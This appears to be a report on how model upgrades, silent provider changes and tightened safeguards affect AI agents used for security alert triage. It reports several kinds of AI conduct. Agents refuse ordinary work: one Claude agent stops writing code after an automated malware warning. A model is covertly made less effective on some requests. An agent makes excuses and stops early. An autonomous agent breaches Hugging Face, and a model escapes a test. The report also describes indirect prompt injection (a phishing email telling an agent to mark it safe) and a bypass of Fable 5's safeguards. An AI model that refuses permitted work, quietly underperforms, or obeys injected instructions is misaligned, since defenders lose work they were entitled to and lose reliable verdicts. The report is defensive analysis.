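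One of their measures is outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its runs scores (2*p* − 1)² for that task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten scores only 0.64. Anyone who runs the old and new versions once each on the same alert may therefore mistake random variation for a change in the model.

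An upgrade can also make an agent less resistant to malicious instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a line in a phishing email telling the agent to mark it as safe. In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, an article published by the testing company Promptfoo, Zang reports that one customer's agent resisted 94% of injection attempts with GPT-4o but 71% with GPT-4.1. The share of successful attacks rose almost fivefold, from 6% to 29%. Zang attributes this to GPT-4.1 following instructions more literally, including those hidden in retrieved documents.

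Microsoft brought GPT-4.1 into Security Copilot in 2025, but Zang's figures do not show how that product performed. They come from a single agent, the article does not give the number of attempts, and Promptfoo has a commercial interest in selling tests. The customer fixed the problem by filtering the model's output, tightening control of its tools and revising the system prompt. Other vendors may have similar protections.

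Larger comparisons suggest that newer or more capable models are not reliably more resistant to attack. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked agents built on 19 models while the agents worked through 40 computing tasks. Attack success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across models and were only weakly related to a model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public hacking competition, attributes resistance more to the model family and its training than to capability.

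*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) found a similar pattern when 22 models refereed a role-playing game in which players tried to persuade them to skip compulsory dice rolls. The newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, did better than their immediate predecessors, but neither family had improved steadily from release to release.

The evidence on refusals is mixed. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour differs less between generations of one model family than between families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, for instance, the rate of needless refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%. But *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found substantially fewer refusals in newer GPT and Claude models and more in a newer Qwen model. A vendor that stays with one provider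 may avoid the largest differences but cannot assume a new version will refuse the same requests as the old one.

### Elastic's test on a staged intrusion

Most of these experiments use tasks that only resemble security work. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, tests models inside an actual security agent. It keeps the agent's instructions, tools, data and prompts the same and changes only the model.

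The agent investigates a staged attack on a Windows computer in which a legitimate-looking Bluetooth program loads a malicious file. Elastic gives that file the digital fingerprint of a harmless test file that antivirus products flag by design, so the correct verdict is always "malicious". Each model receives 21 prompts, three for each of seven kinds of work, ranging from clear requests to vague or slightly misleading ones. Using live tools, it has to look up the file, search the logs and sometimes find the analyst on call and open a real case.

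Elastic records every tool call and hides the models' names before grading. A model that gives a plausible verdict without making the necessary checks can score at most 6 out of 10, so it can't earn full marks by correctly guessing that a file is malicious. Elastic advises against using a model for any task on which it scores 5 or below.

Elastic's current results include several successive model versions. In the table, "alert analysis" means triage of the staged attack, and "agent average" is the average across all seven kinds of work. "Attack Discovery" is a separate test in which the model must sort about 95 alerts into eight unrelated intrusions.

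| Model | Alert analysis | Agent average | Attack Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

GPT-5.5 scored 8 for alert analysis and GPT-6 Sol scored 4, so a vendor that switched models without adapting its agent would have gone from a good score to one that Elastic advises against. The agent average fell much less, from 8.7 to 8.0, because GPT-6 Sol still did well at most other work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost as well as Opus 5 across the agent tasks but was much worse at sorting alerts into separate intrusions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the same as 3.7 Flash for alert analysis, but its score for writing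 automated workflows dropped from 9 to 7.

The alert-analysis scores come from only three prompts about one incident. If a model scored 9 on two prompts and 3 on the third, its average would be 7, so a single bad answer could explain the whole gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Elastic does not publish repeated runs, which would show how much the scores vary by chance.

These results are most useful for predicting what happens when a vendor replaces one named model with another and changes nothing else in its agent. A vendor that rewrites its instructions for the new model may avoid some of the losses. The results are less useful for predicting the effects of changes a provider makes under an unchanged name, which can be as slight as an adjustment to the serving software or as noticeable as the GPT-4o update. Negative flips also can't be identified from scores, because two models that both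 score 9 may fail on different alerts. A vendor would have to run each model several times and compare the old and new verdicts alert by alert to find them.

It would also have to include harmless events. Elastic's 21 agent prompts all concern a real attack, so a model that had become too quick to call events malicious could still get every verdict right. Similarly, a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% on the original 500 numbers, because they were all prime.

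## What can a changed prompt or default setting do when the model stays the same?

Elastic keeps an agent's instructions fixed and changes the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and editing software, went through nearly the reverse in March and April 2026. The software around the models changed while their weights stayed the same, and users complained that Claude had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

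### Effort, memory and length

Claude Code sends a reasoning setting, called effort, with each request to the model. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because at the high setting Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much faster answers on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7 and called the March change "the wrong tradeoff".

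Anthropic disclosed this change in a message inside the program, and a spokesperson said that the changelog listed it, according to Fortune (2026). Users could reverse it with one command, though most stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. But the message appeared only when the change took effect, so for a SOC it would still have been a silent change. If an agent runs unattended, there may also be nobody at the screen to read the message.

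On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume an idle conversation. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that the model can see why it made its earlier edits and tool calls. Anthropic holds recent conversations in a cache, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cached copy expires and the model has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic planned to delete the old reasoning once at that point to shorten the text, then go back to keeping everything.

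Because of a bug, Claude Code instead deleted old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools. The deletions also kept the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. The faulty code had passed human review, automated review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, so Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It released a fix on April 10.

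Six days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor, and added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final response, unless the task required more detail. It also affected people who stayed on Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code's changelog for April 15 to 18 lists dozens of additions and fixes but not the limit. Anthropic removed the limit on April 20, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the limit, combined with other changes to the prompt, hurt coding quality.

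### Why weeks of testing missed the length limit

Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks before release and saw no regressions, because its evaluations were too narrow. It found the drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, a method called ablation.

A drop of this size is also easy to mistake for chance. Suppose an agent's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. On a fresh sample of 100 cases, chance typically moves the score by about three percentage points in either direction. A team would need about 1,800 cases for each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual threshold for statistical significance. It could use fewer if it ran both versions on the same cases.

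Anthropic's staff did not notice the problem in everyday use either, partly because many ran test builds of Claude Code instead of the public one. Anthropic has since promised to move more staff to the public build, run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and release riskier changes gradually.

The three changes also made one another harder to detect. Lower effort affected people who kept the default, the bug affected sessions that had sat idle for over an hour, and the length limit lasted only four days. In early April, a user might have had either of the first two problems, both or neither. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not easily tell the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. None of the three changes was active between April 10 and 16. Quality fell again on the day Opus 4.7 came out, so anyone who had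 just switched models would naturally have blamed the new one.

### Laurenzo's audit of session logs

While Anthropic was investigating, some users tried to measure the decline themselves. In April, Stella Laurenzo posted an audit of Claude Code's session logs on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports. Laurenzo is the director referred to in the title of PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. The audit covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The logs came from the developer Ben Vanik, who published the full report as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the data and wrote the text.

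Claude read 6.6 files for every edit from January 30 to February 12, and 2.0 from March 8 to 23. Between those periods, the share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and Vanik interrupted it more than six times as often.

Anthropic's account supports some of this. Lower effort from March 4 would help explain why Claude read less in March. The March 26 bug fits the complaints about forgetfulness, but the logs end on April 1, so they cover only its first week. The logs contain nothing about the length limit, which Anthropic introduced two weeks after they end. InfoQ therefore goes too far in suggesting that the symptoms in the audit align closely with all three causes.

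Much of the decline also came before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Claude was already down to 2.8 reads per edit in the week of February 16. Boris Cherny, of Anthropic's Claude Code team, replied to the audit with a possible reason. When Opus 4.6 launched on February 9, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think. Anthropic's later account does not list that switch as a cause, and its effect can't be separated from the new model's in the logs because both arrived together. Vanik also ran more simultaneous sessions in early March (five to ten or more) than in February (one to three).

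The report puts most of the blame on another change. Between March 5 and 12, Anthropic gradually stopped showing users Claude's reasoning. Cherny replied that this affected only the display. The report's estimates support his claim, since they show that Claude's reasoning was already about 67% shorter by late February, before Anthropic hid any of it.

The report also suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its computers were busy. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied its changes to reasoning were related to limited computing power. The logs are inconclusive. After March 8, estimated reasoning was about 18% shorter in the evening and at night than during US working hours, although the low points came at 5pm and 7pm Pacific time. Users had suspected the opposite pattern, with shorter reasoning during working hours.

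Vanik wrote a script that caught Claude making excuses or stopping early. It fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but that count deserves less weight than it seems to. Vanik had added each phrase to the script in response to a particular incident, so it was bound to match the period when those incidents occurred. A SOC that built a detector from an agent's recent mistakes would have the same difficulty comparing the agent's current and earlier behavior.

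### Agents built on the SDK and on the API

Anthropic's three changes affected Claude Code, the company's office agent Claude Cowork, and the Claude Agent SDK, which other developers use to build agents on the software behind Claude Code. The changes did not affect the API, which developers use to send requests directly to a model.

A security vendor that calls the API directly sets its own effort level, writes its own system prompt and manages its own conversation history, so none of the changes would have reached its agent. A vendor that built on the Agent SDK could have inherited them even while requesting the same model by exact name. Claude Code keeps an effort level that a user has chosen, so a vendor that had already set it to high should have avoided the March 4 change, but that setting would not have protected its agent from the bug.

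Calling the API directly also gives the vendor more chances to make such mistakes itself. The bug occurred because Claude Code kept asking the API to clear old reasoning, which is an ordinary feature. If a vendor's own software made the same request at every turn, its customers' agents would keep losing their earlier reasoning even though the provider's service was working correctly.

Software of this kind can also divide work between models. InfoQ describes complaints on Reddit that Claude Code passes tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect, and that users can see this only in detailed logs. A vendor that built on similar software could choose one model for its agent while the software passed part of the investigation to another.

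### Faults in the machines that serve the model

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made answers worse while the model names stayed the same. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the API and Claude Code among the affected services, so using the API offered no protection.

McAllister (2025) explains the faults on Anthropic's behalf in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. From August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sharply increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code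 users had at least one message misrouted.

On August 25, a wrong setting on some servers began to give high probabilities to words that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers, and code contained obvious errors. The next day, Anthropic rewrote part of the software that picks each word and removed a workaround from December 2024 that had been hiding a deeper fault. This fault sometimes dropped the most probable word from the list of candidates. Whether the fault occurred depended on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

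Anthropic said its evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's change. Anthropic opened a public incident in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began.

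How much the faults affected customers depended heavily on where they bought the model. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each type needs its own optimisations, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). On Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults did not occur. Two security vendors using the same model that August could therefore have been affected very differently.

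### Malware warnings that stopped ordinary work

Text that a product inserts automatically can make an agent refuse a job or do it badly. Version 2.1.117 of Claude Code, which followed the one that removed the length limit, fixed a fault in subagents, the helpers that a main agent gives parts of a task. According to Anthropic's release notes, a subagent running on a different model from the main agent incorrectly flagged the files it read with a malware warning.

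*Regression*, a post on Hacker News, describes such a warning stopping an agent from working. A developer was using Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, to write code. Each time the agent opened a file, the service added an instruction to check it for malware. The agent checked and found none, but then treated the instruction as a ban on writing or changing any code, and stopped. The developer's company still paid for the session.

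Anthropic confirmed the false warnings in its notes but did not mention refusals, and the fault it fixed may not be the one this developer encountered. The evidence for the refusals is therefore users' testimony, with no count of failed sessions. After one commenter with the same problem told Claude that the code was not malware, Claude stopped scanning the files, but an unattended agent has no user to tell it this.

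Such a refusal is also hard to monitor because it would probably arrive as ordinary text, without the stop code that marks a block by a safeguard classifier.

### How the same faults would look in alert triage

Anthropic's accounts do not describe any effect on security agents, so the following is inferred from how triage works. In the password-spray example, an agent running at lower effort would probably check less before deciding. If the intruder had got into the account, the agent might fetch the failed sign-ins that set off the alert but not the successful one ten minutes later, and close the case as a false alarm. Its verdicts would arrive sooner and cost less, so a manager who tracked only speed and cost would see an improvement. The number of tool calls per alert would be a better warning sign, much as reads per edit were in Vanik's logs.

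Lost reasoning would mainly damage long investigations. Suppose the agent suspects the account, asks the employee about a foreign sign-in and waits two hours for a reply. When it resumes, it still has the sign-in records but not its reasons for doubting them. It might repeat searches it has already run or accept an explanation it had earlier ruled out. The agent would still handle five-minute alerts as before, so a test set of only such alerts would not reveal the problem.

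A length limit would first affect the explanation. An agent limited to a 100-word conclusion might report the sign-in from an unusual country but leave out the new email-forwarding rule that makes it alarming. Analysts would have less information for deciding whether to trust the verdict. The limit could also make the verdict less accurate by shortening the text between tool calls, where the model can detect that two pieces of evidence conflict.

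A prompt that warns an agent to look for malware could stop it halfway through its work. The warning would not seem out of place, because triage agents read suspicious scripts all day. But the agent might correctly identify a malicious script and then decline to write the rule that would detect it on other computers. The failure could go unnoticed unless the vendor's software treated the missing rule as an error.

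Serving faults would be scattered across unrelated alerts. In a SOC that receives 1,000 reported emails a day, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would affect about eight emails if the agent called the model once per email, and more if it called the model several times. Some of those emails would still get the right verdict. An analyst who reran the agent on an email with a wrong verdict might get the correct one and conclude that nothing was wrong.

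A stray Thai character in the wrong place could make a verdict unreadable to the vendor's software, as a change of format can. The fault that dropped the most probable word would be harder to spot. If the model was about to label an email "malicious" and the fault removed that word, the next most likely word might be "harmless". The verdict would be wrong but correctly formatted, so the vendor's software would act on it.

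## What happens to defenders when a provider tightens its safeguards?

The changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 were mistakes, but a provider that tightens its safeguards intends to block more requests, and often knows that some will be legitimate.

### Why incident evidence resembles an attack request

Suppose the password spray succeeds and the intruder gets into a computer. To work out what happened, the agent sends the model the intruder's commands, the script that collected passwords and the address of the server that controlled the script. Someone who wanted help improving that script would send much the same text. The two cases differ in who is asking and whether they have permission, but the evidence doesn't show either of these.

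OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a developer who wants to fix the flaws or from someone who wants to exploit them. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have long created friction for people working in good faith.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four categories by type of task. Anthropic intends its classifiers to block "prohibited" and "high-risk dual use" requests but not "benign" ones. The classifiers let through many "low-risk dual use" requests but still block a large fraction. Log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering count as benign, so most of a SOC's work should get through.

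Closely related tasks can fall into different categories. Taking a malicious program apart to see how it works is benign, but debugging it is prohibited. Password spraying is high-risk dual use, while reading the logs of a password spray is benign. A classifier has to distinguish these requests even when they contain the same commands.

The resulting errors would probably be most common among the alerts that matter most. In a SOC that receives 1,000 reported emails a day, 100 of them real attacks, the provider's classifier might block the analysis of 30 attacks and no harmless emails. The agent would then fail on only 3% of all the emails but 30% of the attacks.

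### Refusal, redirection and suspension

A refusal affects one request. OpenAI distinguishes system-level messages, which can stop a request before the model finishes, from refusals in which the model answers but declines to help. An analyst who gets either kind can see the problem and take over, but an agent responds however it was programmed to. Each call the agent makes to the model could also be refused. If an investigation took 20 calls and each independently had a 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, about a third of investigations would hit at least one block.

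The vendor's software might respond by passing the alert to an analyst, which is slower but safe. It might instead skip the blocked step and continue. The agent would then reach a verdict without the attacker's script, which was probably the most incriminating evidence it had.

When a provider redirects a request, a fallback model answers it and the investigation continues. The software receives a normal verdict and no error appears. The quality of that verdict depends on a model that the vendor may never have tested with its own prompts. Two models can also split a case, with the requested model handling the sign-in records and the fallback model handling the script.

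A suspension stops all requests to the affected models until the provider restores access. The vendor will notice at once, but resending individual alerts won't help. Unless the vendor has another model ready, every alert goes to the analysts or waits.

Safeguards can also delay an answer. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an automated check may run before a response is returned, and the response continues if it is safe. A person may barely notice the wait, but an agent whose software gives up after 30 seconds would treat any later answer as missing.

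### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem during a real intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's machines, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to triage security data, flagged the compromise.

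The company then had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and ran it on its own machines. Its analysis agents used the model to build a timeline, trace which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

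Hugging Face's account is good evidence that safeguards can block a defender in the middle of an incident, but it does not show that an update broke a working agent, because Hugging Face does not report that the same requests had worked before. It also does not name the providers or count the blocked requests, so readers cannot tell whether one strict classifier or several were responsible. If Anthropic was among the providers, the blocks went against the policy it had published for Fable 5, under which incident response is benign.

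Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," it wrote, and it passed its experience on to the providers.

At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack. *The safety penalty*, an essay from Cisco's threat research group, Talos, identifies it as an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped from a test in which its safeguards had been deliberately removed. The essay also reports that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face mentions no delay, though it must have lost some time on the blocked requests. It is unclear how much.

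### Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026

Claude Fable 5 shows how often a provider can change the safeguards around one model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive work.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more of the harmful requests that look innocent but also causes more false alarms. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier launch, which it considered a necessary tradeoff for making the model's other abilities widely available. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company recognised the safeguards would initially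 block some benign requests and was working on improvements. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users had complained within three days of the launch that the safeguards were too broad.

A security vendor that moved from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 would have gotten a more capable model, but probably also had more legitimate requests blocked. The damage depended partly on where blocked requests went. Anthropic's own apps sent blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and a vendor that arranged the same fallback would have sent its own blocked requests to its old model. If the vendor had since rewritten its prompts for Fable 5, the old model might have answered differently than before.

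#### The invisible limits

Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that users could not see. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the model's system card, Anthropic's description of its testing and safeguards. According to the card, Anthropic had begun to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them.

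Anthropic promised to make these limits visible after an outcry. It apologised two days after the launch but kept the limits. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's reasoning for hiding them. Anthropic thought a visible safeguard would take time to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. An invisible one could be narrower, which would let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

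The episode matters to a SOC because it shows that a provider can deliberately make some answers less useful without refusing the request. The limits did not target security work, and Anthropic's cybersecurity blocks were visible. But if a provider limited malware analysis in the same way, a vendor that watched for refusals and changes of model name would see neither.

#### Withdrawal and return

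On June 12, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disagreed with the order, saying that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities.

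The withdrawal probably did limited damage to security products. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which is little time to rebuild an agent around a new model, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. A similar order against a model that vendors had relied on for six months would affect far more SOCs, and it might come with as little warning as this one did.

The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also said the classifier would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Security agents that read suspicious scripts or write detection rules do similar work.

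The model kept the same name, so a vendor that had tested it between June 9 and 12 could easily have assumed that those results still held. Anthropic announced the new classifier on June 30, while the model was still offline. Anthropic's customers knew a change was coming but could not test it before it went live, which makes it a silent change despite the detailed announcement.

Anthropic has since narrowed one of Fable 5's safeguards with a classifier that lets through many more benign biology requests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). This is not evidence that the cybersecurity classifier has become less strict, but Anthropic did say that it would keep refining that classifier to reduce false positives. If it does, an agent would later be able to give verdicts on some alerts that it could not analyse in July, even if its vendor changed nothing.

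### Redirected requests in Codex

OpenAI introduced stricter cybersecurity safeguards in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which matches safeguards to dangerous capabilities. A High model can remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable but could not rule it out.

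The safeguards affected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that when automated monitors flagged a request as risky, OpenAI sent it to the less capable GPT-5.2. The user saw a notice, and the logs recorded which model answered. After repeated flags, OpenAI could redirect all requests from that account until the user resolved the flags through verification or the restriction ended.

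Users reported false flags for work on login code and network protocols, and in one case for redesigning a user interface. Vaughan collected these reports from Codex's public issue tracker. Because people go there to report problems, the reports show what kind of work can trigger a flag but not how often.

One user reported in *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post from the week after the model's release, that Codex had worked normally since the morning but then became much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. This is a single report, but it suggests that even a person watching the screen may first notice a redirection as a vague change in quality. With an unattended security agent, the change would appear only in its logs and verdicts.

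OpenAI later described handling some flagged requests to certain GPT-5.6 models differently, by running an extra check before the user saw the answer. During the wait, OpenAI might let the user retry with a faster, less capable model, and it promised that this control would not silently switch models. If an account sent many risky requests, the check could temporarily run on all its requests, including those unrelated to security. OpenAI has since removed that detail from its help page, so it may no longer apply.

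In July, Vaughan (2026) described Codex still redirecting high-risk GPT-5.6 Sol traffic to GPT-5.2 and hiding some responses entirely. According to OpenAI's current troubleshooting advice, users may also see a message about a fallback model. A vendor has to prepare its software for several responses to the same kind of request, and the provider can change which one the software gets.

### One account for many customers

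A security vendor is more likely to use OpenAI's API than Codex, and the API's rules allow a broader penalty. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. If suspicious activity in an organisation's traffic passes thresholds that OpenAI does not publish, the company may temporarily revoke the organisation's access to these models, and requests return the error code `cyber_policy`. OpenAI expects the safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic but warns that they may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work.

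The rule applies to specialist security models and also to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) confirms that the company has rated Sol as High too.

The scope of a suspension depends on `safety_identifier`, a field developers can add to each request to show which end user it came from. If the developer sends a unique identifier for each user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the developer's whole OpenAI account.

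Suppose a vendor protects 200 customers through one such account and sends no identifiers. An intruder breaks into one customer's systems, and the agent submits thousands of attack commands for analysis, much as Hugging Face did. OpenAI's monitoring detects a burst of suspicious activity from the vendor and suspends its account. The other 199 customers also lose the model, although nothing in their own traffic was unusual.

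OpenAI refers to a seven-day period during which an organisation can appeal to its support team. If each customer received 1,000 reported emails a day and the suspension lasted the full week, 1.4 million emails would have to be handled another way. At three minutes each, an analyst would need 50 hours to review one day of one customer's emails.

This example is hypothetical, and OpenAI does not say how often it suspends whole organisations. The vendor could also limit the disruption by switching to another provider or to a less capable OpenAI model, since the suspension covers only models with the higher ratings. But if it had not tested the replacement beforehand, its customers would be relying on an unproven agent during an incident.

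Sending identifiers is an easy improvement, but the vendor has to decide what counts as an end user when software starts most investigations. With one identifier per customer, OpenAI could suspend the affected customer without cutting off the other 199, but the suspended customer would be the one with an intruder in its network. Separate identifiers for each analyst or agent would limit the loss further, if OpenAI accepts them as end users.

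For vendors that use Zero Data Retention, an arrangement that limits what OpenAI stores, OpenAI can also block individual requests. The error may arrive in the middle of a streamed answer, so an agent could receive half an explanation and no verdict. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 to help it investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. For a SOC, that data may include stolen passwords and private emails.

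### Programmes for verified defenders

Since the same text can come from a defender or an attacker, providers have begun to check who is sending it. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, alongside the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards. In August it expanded the programme, now called Daybreak, and acknowledged that its system-level safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from several companies' models, but gives no figures for ordinary SOC work.

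Daybreak has two tiers. Blue is for most defenders and covers tasks such as incident response and malware analysis. Red adds specially trained security models for approved work such as testing whether a vulnerability can be exploited.

Approval removes only some of the obstacles. In OpenAI's test of advanced, mostly offensive requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist model available under Red, completed 95.0%. Blue made little difference because it relaxed the safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refused. The test did not cover incident analysis, so Blue may help a SOC much more than it did here.

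The benefit also depends on the exact model. OpenAI currently offers reduced refusals under Blue for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol. A SOC that upgraded its agent from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol would return to standard safeguards even though its approval had not changed.

Organisations with Red approval can run into a similar problem because of a default setting. With earlier models, an API request that did not specify a Daybreak tier used the highest one available. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, the same request gets standard safeguards. A developer who changed only the model name could therefore see more refusals and blame the new model, when the cause was that the request did not specify a tier.

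Customers approved for Daybreak can't extend that approval to a vendor's product, because OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal work and forbids its use in services for outside customers. A security operations center might have Blue access for its own analysts while the agent it bought still runs under standard safeguards.

Vendors can apply separately to become partners that build OpenAI's security models into their products, but OpenAI does not guarantee acceptance. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists Elastic, which uses the models to improve alert triage, and Proofpoint, whose SOC Analyst Agent uses them to speed up investigations and recommend next steps that people control. Two security agents based on OpenAI models could treat the same malicious script very differently if only one vendor is a partner.

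### The case for safeguards and Cisco Talos's complaint

OpenAI and Anthropic justify their safeguards mainly by the harm their models could do if misused. The abilities that help a defender find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Without the safeguards on Fable 5, anyone with an account could use that ability. Anthropic intends to keep blocking high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to users it knows are legitimate.

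Cisco Talos accepts that guardrails make sense for ordinary businesses but calls them "a bug" in a SOC. It uses the term "safety penalty" for the time defenders lose when a model refuses to explain an exploit or unscramble malicious code and an analyst has to do it by hand. Attackers can avoid this penalty by choosing a model with fewer restrictions. Talos also objects to providers changing a model silently, because a policy decision made outside the SOC could then break its work overnight. It wants organisations to measure how often their models refuse and to control the safeguards themselves.

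Talos makes a stronger case that defenders lack control over their tools than that refusals slow them down. Fable 5's new classifier and the changing treatment of flagged Codex requests both show that providers can change, on short notice, what defenders are able to do. But Talos does not measure how much time defenders lose to refusals, and Hugging Face is its only detailed example. Talos also gives no test results for its claim that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning.

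The Talos essay is less useful to a provider that must decide which requests to allow. Anyone can claim to work in a SOC, so removing the safeguards for everyone who asks would also remove them for attackers. Verification addresses this problem. The essay does not discuss verification, even though Cisco is a Daybreak partner and is testing both tiers for use in its products.

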